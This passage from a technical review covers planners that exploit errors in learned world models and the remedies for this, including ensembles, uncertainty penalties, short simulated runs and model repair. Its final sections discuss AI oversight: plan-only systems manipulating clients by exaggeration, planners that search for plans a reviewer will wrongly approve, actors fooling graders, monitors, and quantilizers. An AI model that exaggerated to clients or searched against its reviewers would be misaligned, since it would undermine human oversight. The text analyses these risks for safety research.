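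Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, asked whether failures come from how the model ranks plans or from a search that misses good ones. For each failed problem, they calculated the predicted cost of a plan known to work. On Wall, this was lower than the predicted cost of CEM's best final candidate in 19 of 25 failures, so the model ranked the working plan higher but CEM did not find it. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, because CEM can move from a good plan to a bad one with a lower predicted cost and still miss another good plan whose predicted cost is lower than both.

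On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known plan never had a lower cost than CEM's candidates. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost from the images the robot actually reached, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When they computed it from the model's predictions of those images, the score was 0.54. A search four times as large brought the robot closer to the goal only in settings where most failures came from the search.

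The closest independent replication is very small. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) used LeWM on PushT with a small trained network that improves a plan step by step, and varied only the number of improvements at a single decision. Out of 16 runs at each setting, 9 succeeded with 4 improvements, 8 with 8 improvements and 7 with 12. In one run, the plan after 4 improvements had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while the plan after 12 had a lower predicted cost of 10.3 and failed.

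The 16 runs paired each of eight starting scenes with two versions of the model, and every change in outcome occurred in the same scene. Chen lists errors in the model as one possible cause, along with a poor measure of distance to the goal and decisions later in the run.

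## Methods that keep planners away from model errors

The round-trip check penalizes plans whose actions don't match the movement the model predicts. Other methods either limit how much the planner relies on the model or correct the model in the places the planner tends to reach.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different samples of the data. The models make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions diverge where data are scarce because each model extrapolates differently. Disagreement between the models is therefore a rough sign that their predictions may be wrong.

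In the box-pushing example, the recorded pushes used forces from 1 to 4, and the real box tips over at any force above 5. Suppose three models match all the recorded pushes but differ beyond them, and the robot can choose a force of 4, 5 or 10:

| Force | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Standard deviation | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 0 cm | 40 cm |
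| 5 | 50 cm | 48 cm | 46 cm | 48 cm | 1.6 cm | 50 cm |
| 10 | 100 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm | 60 cm | 32.7 cm | 0 cm |

A planner that only averages the predictions still chooses 10 and knocks the box over. It benefits from the ensemble here only if it also takes into account how much the predictions disagree.

In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues used an ensemble to train policies, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, by Chua, Calandra and colleagues, used one to search for plans. Janner and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that ensembles can stop an optimizer from exploiting a model's inaccuracies.

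Each network in Chua and colleagues' ensemble predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one, which helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The range within each network's prediction represents randomness that more data wouldn't remove, as in the roll of a die. Disagreement between networks represents uncertainty due to missing data, such as the effect of a push at force 10 when nobody has recorded one.

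Janner and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble and picked one network at random for each simulated step. This makes one network's mistake harder to exploit. If an exploit works only when one particular network out of five makes three predictions in a row, it succeeds in one run out of 125 on average.

Disagreement between networks is a useful but imprecise warning sign. *Dream-MPC* used five networks to estimate future reward in a task where a simulated dog has to run. Runs with more disagreement earned much less reward, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 for three ways of choosing actions. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of the error in the estimates, from 0.46 to 0.68.

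Comparing the models in an ensemble doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. If all three box models extended the straight line, they would agree on 100 cm. The faulty positions in the Wall data may have led the models to share a mistake in this way.

### Pessimism

A planner can treat uncertainty as a cost. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, did this for offline learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. They replaced the reward with

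r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much the error counts. Yu and colleagues based u on the spread that the networks themselves predict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes disagreement between models as the typical measure in methods of this kind.

With the standard deviation from the table above as u, the choice of force depends on λ:

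| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for force 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Score for force 5 | 48 | 46.4 | 38.2 |
| Score for force 10 | 60 | 27.3 | −136 |
| Force chosen | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Real distance | 0 cm | 50 cm | 40 cm |

With a moderate penalty, the planner avoids the bad choice and picks the best push, which is at force 5. A larger penalty rules out the best push too, because nobody recorded a push at that force.

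Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020) used a hard limit instead in *MOReL*. If any two models' predictions for an action differ by more than a set threshold, the simulated run enters a state called HALT and stays there:

- next state = HALT if the largest disagreement exceeds the threshold, or if the run is already in HALT; otherwise, the state the model predicts
- reward = −κ in HALT, and r(s, a) everywhere else.

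The largest disagreements in the box example are 0, 4 and 80 cm. A threshold of 10 cm allows forces 4 and 5, while a threshold of 2 cm allows only 4. Stern and Juba's safe action models are stricter still, since they allow only what the recorded runs prove.

Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Suppose a robot has to cross a poorly recorded stretch of floor to collect a reward of 10. If the penalty for crossing is 2, the predicted net gain under MOPO is still 8. MOReL ends the simulated run at the first step where disagreement exceeds the threshold, so the policy never learns to cross.

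#### What the penalty guarantees

Yu and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the predicted return is never higher than the real one on average. For rewards between 0 and 1, the argument goes like this:

1. At each simulated step, the model may predict a better next state than the real one. The difference between the real values of those two states is that step's contribution to the overstatement.
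2. No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so the contribution is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the model's error at that step, measured by total variation distance.
3. If u is at least as large as the error everywhere and λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalty covers the whole overstatement.

In the walking robot example, the model ranks the two gaits in the wrong order. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, λ is 10, so a model error of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.1 per step. Over the 11 steps, this lowers the predicted return of the risky gait from 11 to 9.9, just below the real return of 10.

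The safe gait gets the same penalty for each step until the robot falls. Because the model wrongly predicts some falls, the penalty adds up to 1 instead of 1.1. This lowers the predicted return from 10 to 9, although the real return is 11. The penalty corrects the forecast, but the robot still chooses the risky gait because the model's error is equally large for both gaits.

The guarantee also needs a reliable upper limit on the model's error, which engineers rarely have. Yu and colleagues used heuristics to estimate the error. At γ = 0.99, the theoretical λ is 99, so an estimated error of just over 1% would cancel the highest possible reward for a step.

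#### Results with pessimistic methods

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for several methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs by simulated robots, where 100 is roughly an expert's level. MOPO averages 70 over 12 data sets, compared with 36 for imitating the recorded actions. MOBILE, a later method that also penalizes uncertainty, averages 80.

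Three of these data sets include expert runs. MOPO scores 82, 91 and 113 on them, while MOBILE scores at least 108 on all three. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include expert runs.

Researchers still use uncertainty penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

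Adding a penalty to a finished system can severely reduce its performance. *Dream-MPC* added one to the sampling planner of an existing system, TD-MPC2, without retraining its model. On Reach, where a simulated humanoid moves its hand to a target, the average return fell from 5,037 to 399. With a second system, BMPC, it fell from 4,125 to 2,279.

The scale of the penalty may be one reason. The penalty was the average value estimate multiplied by the standard deviation of the estimates, so doubling every value would quadruple it, and returns on Reach are far higher than on the other tasks. But the same penalty had little effect on Dream-MPC's own search, which achieved a return of 4,348 on Reach with it and 4,239 without. That search stays close to the actions a trained policy suggests, so it considers fewer unusual plans that the penalty could rule out.

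### Short simulated runs from real states

Errors grow with each simulated step, so engineers can also limit how long a simulated run lasts. Janner and colleagues' method from 2019, MBPO, repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the system stores what happens.
2. An ensemble learns from all the stored data.
3. The system picks stored states at random and simulates k steps from each, using the current policy.
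4. The policy trains on the simulated steps.

The stored states come from every stage of the task, so the policy can practise the end of a long run without simulating everything before it. Earlier methods, including the one by Kurutach and colleagues, started each simulated run at the beginning of the task. According to Janner and colleagues, this meant the researchers had to test on shortened versions of the benchmarks.

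On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule gradually raised k, the number of steps in each model run, from 1 to 15. Keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

The method also needed much less real data. On a four-legged robot called Ant, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard method without a model did after 3 million.

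#### Predicted and real returns on Hopper

Janner and colleagues ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment (here, a physics simulator). The two returns agreed closely, and the researchers concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the runs in the model are short enough. The model also tended to predict returns that were too low on the other tasks.

This is evidence that exploitation isn't inevitable in practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost any imperfect model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but the Hopper policy shows that training doesn't have to end with a policy that the model overrates. MBPO also keeps collecting real data, so if the policy moves towards a model error, the next round of training can correct that error. Offline methods can't make this correction because they collect no new data.

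#### How long a run should be

Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the real return can fall below the simulated one. For rewards of at most r_max, their formula simplifies to

2r_max [ε_π γᵏ/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)],

where ε_π measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. Longer runs reduce the first term, because the current policy controls more of what happens, but increase the second.

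Extending a run from k to k + 1 steps improves the guarantee only if γᵏε_π > ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m is above 0.1, the guarantee is best when the model isn't used at all.

In practice, engineers measure the model's error on data from the old policy. A first version of the theorem allowed for the change of policy by replacing ε_m with the old error plus 2ε_π. That sum is always larger than ε_π, so the best run length was always zero. Janner and colleagues measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy changes. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which gave them a reason to use short runs rather than none.

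This calculation concerns the length of simulated runs. The safe horizon described earlier limits how much later rewards count, which is a separate choice.

### Failures that remain with a perfect model

Short runs can cause a failure that looks like model exploitation. Many methods that use them also learn a value function, and they update each state's value from the reward and the value of the next state:

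value of s ← r + γ × value of s′.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of rooms, the recorded data cover rooms 1 to 3, and each simulated run lasts two steps. A run from room 3 can pass through room 4 and end in room 5. The robot takes an action in room 4, so training corrects that room's value. But the run ends before the robot can act in room 5, so training never corrects that room's value.

If the value network starts with an estimate of 50 for room 5, and γ is 0.9, training sets the value of room 4 to about 45 and that of room 3 to about 40. The policy learns to head for room 5 even if nothing is there. Because a neural network's estimates for similar states tend to move together, raising the value of room 4 can also raise that of room 5, and the values may keep growing.

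Sims and colleagues use "edge-of-reach" for states, like room 5, that a simulated run can reach at its last step but no policy can reach sooner. They tested the effect by giving offline methods a perfect model in place of the learned one. All the uncertainty penalties then become zero, so MOBILE's results represent every method that relies on such penalties. They propose their own method, RAVL, as an alternative.

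| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 72 | 72 | 77 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 108 | 85 | 109 |
| Hopper, medium | 107 | 17 | 102 |
| Hopper, mixed | 104 | 72 | 101 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walker2d, medium | 88 | 7 | 101 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 90 | 8 | 86 |
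| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115 | 8 | 104 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with a perfect model. This fits the Walker2d results and two of the Hopper results, but the Halfcheetah scores barely change on two of the three data sets.

The explanation was tested in a simple two-dimensional world where the model was exact. Training collapsed there as well, but supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, let the policy learn the task.

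If errors in the learned models had caused the huge value estimates, the simulated rewards during training would have had to be around 100 million. They stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real rewards.

RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for each next state. The estimates vary most for states whose values training never corrects, so these states receive low values. RAVL doesn't penalize model uncertainty, yet with learned models it averages 77 over the 12 D4RL data sets, close to MOBILE's 80.

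Sims and colleagues therefore think penalties such as MOPO's work largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where the models are least certain, so penalizing uncertainty also keeps the policy away from those states. Their case is strong for D4RL, where they describe the learned models as highly accurate, but they acknowledge that model errors may matter more elsewhere.

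The objection also applies only to methods that combine short runs with a learned value function. Untrained values can't explain why Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller failed, since it learned from the total score of each simulated run, or why the planners failed on Wall, since they used only the predicted distance to the goal.

### Replanning close to a trained policy

Dream-MPC, presented in May 2026, replans at every step and limits how far the search can move from familiar behaviour. Each time, a trained policy proposes five action sequences. The planner adjusts each with a single gradient step and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

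The small gaps between predicted and real returns mentioned earlier come from Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a motor has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. The version tested there looked 15 steps ahead and had no uncertainty penalty, so the penalty can't explain the small gaps.

Besides the short horizon and replanning, how much the planner searches probably matters. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) started from random actions and used many gradient steps. On PointMaze, the predicted distance to the goal fell steadily while the real distance did not. With the cross-entropy method (CEM), the two distances stayed close. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' results, in which CEM lost none of the PointMaze problems it had solved.

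Dream-MPC evaluates only a few plans near the policy's suggestions, so it relies on the policy being good and can miss a much better plan further away. With the strong policy from BMPC, it succeeded in 79% of runs on eight robot-arm tasks, compared with 58% for BMPC's own sampling search. With the weaker policy from TD-MPC2, its average return on eight movement tasks was 433, compared with 657 for TD-MPC2 with sampling.

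### Retraining the model on what the planner proposes

A pessimistic planner avoids places where the model may be wrong. Engineers can instead use the plans that the planner ranks highest to improve the model.

#### Online and adversarial world modelling

Agrawal and colleagues tested two ways of retraining the DINO-WM model. In one, called online world modelling, the planner searches for a plan that leads from the start of a recorded run to its end. A simulator carries out the plan, and the model trains on the result. In the box example, the planner would propose a push of 10, the simulator would show the box tipping over, and the model would train on that outcome.

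Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. For each recorded step, a program finds a small change to the state and action that greatly increases the model's prediction error. The model then trains to predict the original next state from the altered input:

minimize the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where z is the compressed state, z′ the recorded next one, and the maximum is over changes δ up to a fixed size. This makes the predictions vary more smoothly as the actions change, which gives the gradient search fewer false optima to settle in.

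These are the success rates with replanning in the paper's 2026 revision:

| Task | Gradient search, original model | After online modelling | After adversarial modelling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Online modelling helped only on PointMaze, and even there it didn't reduce the gap between predicted and real distances. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that adding data from the planner's own plans isn't enough to make gradient search work. The labelling error that Tian and colleagues found may also have contributed to the Wall result, because further training on data with that error wouldn't correct it.

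Despite this finding, data from the optimizer's own behaviour can be useful. Jiang and colleagues got a clear improvement by updating their video model with runs of the improved policy. They were training a policy rather than following gradients through the model to adjust each plan, so the smoothness of the predictions may have mattered less.

Adversarial modelling also trains the model on slightly false examples. If a push of 3 moved the box 30 cm, the model may have to predict 30 cm for a push of 3.2 too. Small changes to the inputs do little harm, but Agrawal and colleagues found that large ones can make planning worse.

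#### Repairing a model from preferences

*RENEW*, from July 2026, describes a way to correct a model without new recordings by showing a person two simulated movements and asking which is more realistic. In the maze with a faulty wall, a person asked to choose the more successful run might pick the one that goes through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner, but would reject it if asked which run is more realistic.

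The method turns each answer into a training signal by comparing how likely the model considers the two movements. For single steps, it sets the probability that a person prefers movement 0 to

p₀ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the two movements. If the model gives 0.1 to stopping at the wall and 0.9 to passing through it, the formula predicts only a 10% chance that the person will prefer stopping. When the person does prefer it, training raises p₀ relative to p₁.

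Random questions would mostly be about steps the model already predicts well. RENEW therefore asks more often about states where an ensemble disagrees. The researchers compared this with random questions on mazes, using 1,600 answers for each method. The table gives the share of steps that the model predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
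| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, random questions made the model's predictions worse, while RENEW improved them. The researchers suggest that random questions can overwrite what the model had already learned correctly.

The answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people, who would make mistakes. The main results also measure the accuracy of predictions, not the success of plans. A model that predicts 97% of the steps in a maze correctly may still wrongly predict that an agent can pass through one wall, and a planner needs only one such error to find a false shortcut. If all the models in the ensemble share the error, RENEW's questions won't specifically target it.

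### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What the planner may miss | Data needed | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a penalty | Good plans that the data barely cover | None beyond the recordings | Training and running several models |
| Short simulated runs | Rewards beyond the run, if their values are wrong | Real states to start from | Many short simulations |
| Replanning near a policy | Good plans far from the policy's suggestions | A new observation at each step | A new search at each step |
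| Online world modelling | No deliberate restriction | A simulator or real trials | Repeated planning and training |
| Adversarial world modelling | Effects of small differences between actions | None beyond the recordings | Extra training |
| RENEW | No deliberate restriction | Answers about realism | Repeated training |

The methods differ most in the data they need. Online modelling requires running plans that may fail, which is easy in a simulator but can damage a real robot. Collecting preferences avoids that risk, but each preference provides little information. In experiments, models trained from scratch on preferences alone needed about a million of them to reach an error comparable to that of models trained on 1,000 ordinary recorded steps. Preferences are therefore more practical for repairing a model than for building one.

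Computing time depends on the hardware as well as the amount of searching. Dream-MPC evaluates its model 15 times per decision, while the sampling planner it replaces does so 9,216 times. Yet the two take almost the same time on Acrobot Swingup (18.2 and 18.8 milliseconds) when run on a graphics card, which can evaluate many sequences at once. The difference in evaluations may matter more on a robot's own small computer.

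Agrawal and colleagues found a larger speedup. Gradient search with their adversarially trained model performed as well as CEM, or nearly as well, in about a tenth of the time. On PushT, planning one sequence of actions took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, compared with between a few minutes and over half an hour for CEM. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether their method could run reliably and fast enough on a physical robot.

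## What this means for systems that output plans but do not act

A plan that succeeds in a planner's world model only because the model is wrong will fail whether the planner or a person carries it out. The problem therefore remains when a system only proposes plans and a person decides whether to carry them out. Some researchers see this division of labour as a safeguard against powerful AI systems, because the program changes nothing by itself.

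### The case for separating planning from acting

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from many systems with limited tasks, without building a single agent that pursues goals in the world. In his example of an engineering design system, some components discuss the client's wishes and turn them into a specification. The core of the system then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. No component has the task of improving itself or of steering the world towards some preferred state.

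A system that only outputs plans could still affect the world by manipulating its clients. According to Drexler, whether it does depends on what the developers optimize its advice for. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client accepts it and nothing otherwise. If clients accept an honest description of the plan half the time and an exaggerated one 90% of the time, exaggerating raises the expected value from 5 to 9.

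- If developers optimize for results, the honest description scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the exaggerated one 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- If they optimize for results given that the client accepts, both descriptions score 10.

The second objective doesn't reward exaggeration. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

He expects people to keep control of long-term strategy, where the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. He reasons that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that a person in a hurry could choose quickly from a menu of "presumably excellent options".

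### Bad plans without bad aims

That presumption depends on the world model. Drexler's design system scores candidates in a simulation, so it can select a design that scores well because the simulation is wrong. The planner doesn't need aims of its own for this to happen, and neither did the Doom controller.

A planner can therefore have no aims beyond its task and still produce plans that are unsafe to carry out. For example, a route planner with an old map sends drivers to a closed bridge. The reverse is also possible, since an adviser that secretly favours one supplier may recommend a plan that works perfectly well. A search for signs of manipulation could expose the adviser's bias but not the error in the map.

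Drexler recognises part of this, noting that removing the incentive to manipulate doesn't rule out options that meet an objective in a perverse way. Avoiding them, he says, depends on the quality of the options and their assessment. He also says that human oversight of design is "not enough to avoid enormous problems", since people can get what they think they want and still be worse off.

Offering several options doesn't necessarily help. Drexler suggests judging them by Pareto criteria, which discard an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the flawed ball-carrying domain, the impossible plan for two balls takes five actions and the working plan takes seven. If the planner predicts the same result for both, the criteria discard the working plan because it is longer.

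### What a reviewer can catch

Separating planning from acting gives people time to check a plan before it can do harm. How many errors they catch depends on what they know that the model doesn't. A person who knows that the robot has one hand will reject the five-action plan, while a validator that uses the planner's own domain will accept it. The model's predictions may not help the reviewer, since on Wall and Cube they barely distinguished working plans from failing ones.

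*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for redundant components: if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. The rule also applies to a model and its reviewer. If each misses one constraint in 100, independently of the other, both miss the same one once in 10,000. But if the reviewer learned the task from the same manual as the domain's author, the two people may overlook the same constraints, and the joint rate could be close to one in 100.

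#### Searching for a plan that the reviewer approves

Review becomes less reliable when the planner uses the reviewer's verdicts to choose its next plan. If a reviewer rejects 90% of faulty plans, a single faulty plan has a 10% chance of approval. But if the planner submits a different faulty plan after each rejection, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that one of the first ten is approved is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After 20 attempts it is 88%.

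The planner may have many faulty plans to submit. With four balls, the flawed domain allows 576 different nine-action plans, one for each order of picking up and putting down the balls, and none of them works. If the reviewer explains the first rejection and someone adds the missing line to the domain, that one fix rules out all 576. Rejections are therefore more useful for repairing the model than for guiding the search.

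*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about AI systems that help supervise a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if developers optimize it against the helper's output, and less likely if its objective is largely independent of that output. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's approval is better evidence that a plan is good when the planner hasn't already searched for plans the reviewer would approve.

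#### Turner's objection and the replies

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) criticized designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the grader scores each plan by estimating how many diamonds it will produce. An actor that cares only about the score will search for plans that fool the grader. An exhaustive search for the highest-scoring plan will also find such plans, even without that motive, because considering every plan maximizes the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring option to be overrated.

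Turner's remedy is to build an agent that cares about diamonds themselves. If it noticed that a plan scored well only because of an evaluation error, it would reject the plan, since the plan wouldn't produce diamonds. This is nearly the opposite of Drexler's approach, which tries to avoid giving the system aims in the world. Turner's remedy solves only part of the problem, because the agent has a reason to check its plans but can't recognise an error if nothing it knows conflicts with its model.

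On the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that planning may be too useful to give up, in which case developers will have to find a safe way to do it. Turner replied that he objected to particular designs, not to planning itself. He usually considers at most three plans, he said, and relies on habits of thought to come up with good ones. Another reader asked whether choosing the best of a few plans is just a smaller version of the same search. Turner accepted that some risk of finding a deceptive plan remains, but thought it much lower than in an exhaustive search.

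Another objection compared graders to charitable funders. Funders receive many proposals, some from people trying to game the process, and they respond by making their evaluations harder to fool rather than giving up on grant-making. Turner replied that funders have to live with such applicants, whereas an engineer designing a system can avoid creating them. This is a good reason not to train a planner on its reviewer's approval. But funders show that an imperfect grader can still be useful when the search against it is limited and the grader can investigate a proposal independently.

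### Proving that a plan is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues propose replacing fallible judgement with proof where possible. Their "guaranteed safe" systems have three parts. A world model describes the effects of the AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may also establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Because the verifier checks the output, the program that produced it can remain a black box.

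A proof that a plan meets its specification inherits any errors in the world model. Suppose the specification says that a car must never enter a closed road, but the map still shows a closed bridge as open. The verifier can correctly prove that the bridge route meets the specification on that map, even though a driver who follows the route will reach a barrier.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They answer that:

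- the model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee accordingly
- an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible
- every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The second answer shows at most that an accurate model could exist. Engineers would still have to produce one that a verifier can use and people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as the one that learned Doom, is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3.

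They illustrate the first answer with a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that the verifier has proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

The ε in this calculation must hold for the plan the planner chooses. An average error rate from ordinary operation isn't enough. Suppose engineers count an error whenever the model allows an action that then fails. In recorded runs of the one-handed robot, the hand is always empty before a pick-up, so the engineers would count no errors in the flawed domain, even though the five-action plan always fails at its second step.

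#### Cautious models and monitoring

A follow-up essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model can support a valid proof without being exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation. Such a model allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A map like this would mark the bridge as possibly closed, and the verifier would reject any route that works only if the bridge is open.

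However, a cautious model may rule out too much. For example, a map that marks every road as possibly closed rules out every route. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and useful. In another comment, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. That keeps the model understandable, but someone still has to choose a set that covers what people might actually do and is narrow enough for a proof to succeed.

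The essay also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions while the system runs. If they differ, a more conservative backup takes over. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor tests that assumption. This answers the critic's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee.

When a system only outputs plans, whoever carries out a plan has to monitor its execution, so the planner should supply its predicted states along with the actions. In the flawed ball domain, the model predicts that the hand will still be empty after the first pick-up. A person or sensor can detect that the hand is full, and execution can stop before the second step. Monitoring is less useful when the first visible difference from the prediction is the accident itself, or when there is no safe way to stop.

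### Choosing at random from good plans

A quantilizer limits how hard the system searches for a high score. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. She was concerned with systems whose stated goal leaves out something people care about, such as one that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The method also applies when the goal is right but the world model is wrong.

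A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans that experienced people would make. It ranks them by predicted score, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the trusted distribution.

#### The limit on harm

Let T(x) be the probability of plan x in the trusted distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(x) the harm it would cause, which is never negative.

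1. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under T. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q.
2. All other plans get a probability of 0. Therefore Q(x) ≤ T(x)/q for every plan.
3. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ T(x)c(x).

The expected harm is thus at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. For example, if the trusted distribution has a one in 1,000 risk of an accident and q = 0.01, the risk could rise to at most one in ten.

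The earlier example with one flawed plan in 1,000 reaches this limit. Each flawed plan has a predicted value of 10 and a true value of −5, so the flawed plans are all at the top of the ranking:

| q | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.00 |

The limit doesn't depend on the size of the model's error. Raising the predicted value of the flawed plans from 10 to 1,000 would leave the table unchanged. The size of the error does matter under softmax, which makes a plan's probability proportional to e raised to its predicted value. One of Turner's readers preferred softmax to always picking the top plan, but another objected that the two rules make almost the same choice when one option's predicted value is far above the rest. With 999 ordinary plans and one flawed plan, softmax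 would pick the flawed one about 89% of the time.

#### What a quantilizer gives up and assumes

The limit applies to good plans too. If an excellent plan has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. A smaller q makes better plans more likely to be picked, but it weakens the protection against harm.

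The risk also grows with use. If each of ten separate plans has a 10% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 65%. And if the system quantilizes three successive steps separately instead of choosing a whole plan, the factor of 100 can apply three times, for a combined factor of a million.

The protection quantilization offers depends on the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but won't often make those same mistakes when demonstrating the task. This assumption fits the one-handed robot, since recorded runs by a working robot never include a second pick-up with a full hand. The five-action plan has a probability of zero in those runs, and its probability remains zero after dividing by q.

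Random actions would be a poor base distribution for a quantilizer. In the maze where the model's wall has a hole, one random action sequence in 64 follows the false route, which has the best predicted score because it is the shortest. Since 1 in 64 is more than 1%, the false route fills the top 1% of sequences, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always choose it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that explores every state, some of which display a false reward. The agent then picks at random among the states whose displayed reward is above a threshold and stays there. Suppose one state in 100 displays the maximum reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that always picks the highest displayed reward settles in that state. If ten states pass the threshold, the randomizing agent ends up there only 10% of the time. The paper proves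 that if the agent can stay in any state it chooses, its average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupt states does.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler approximation, in which the planner draws N plans from the trusted distribution and takes the best. Any given plan is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in a single draw, so 100 draws limit harm as much as q = 0.01. An ordinary sampling planner that compares 100 plans already has this protection if it samples from a trusted distribution. The cross-entropy method loses this protection after the first round, because it then samples near the plans with the best predicted scores.

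The same commenter summarises Taylor's theorem that no method can guarantee a better result than a quantilizer if all we know about the true cost is that it is low on average under the trusted distribution. Doing better requires some knowledge of where the model is wrong, which a reviewer or monitor may have. How to train a quantilizer in practice is still an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.
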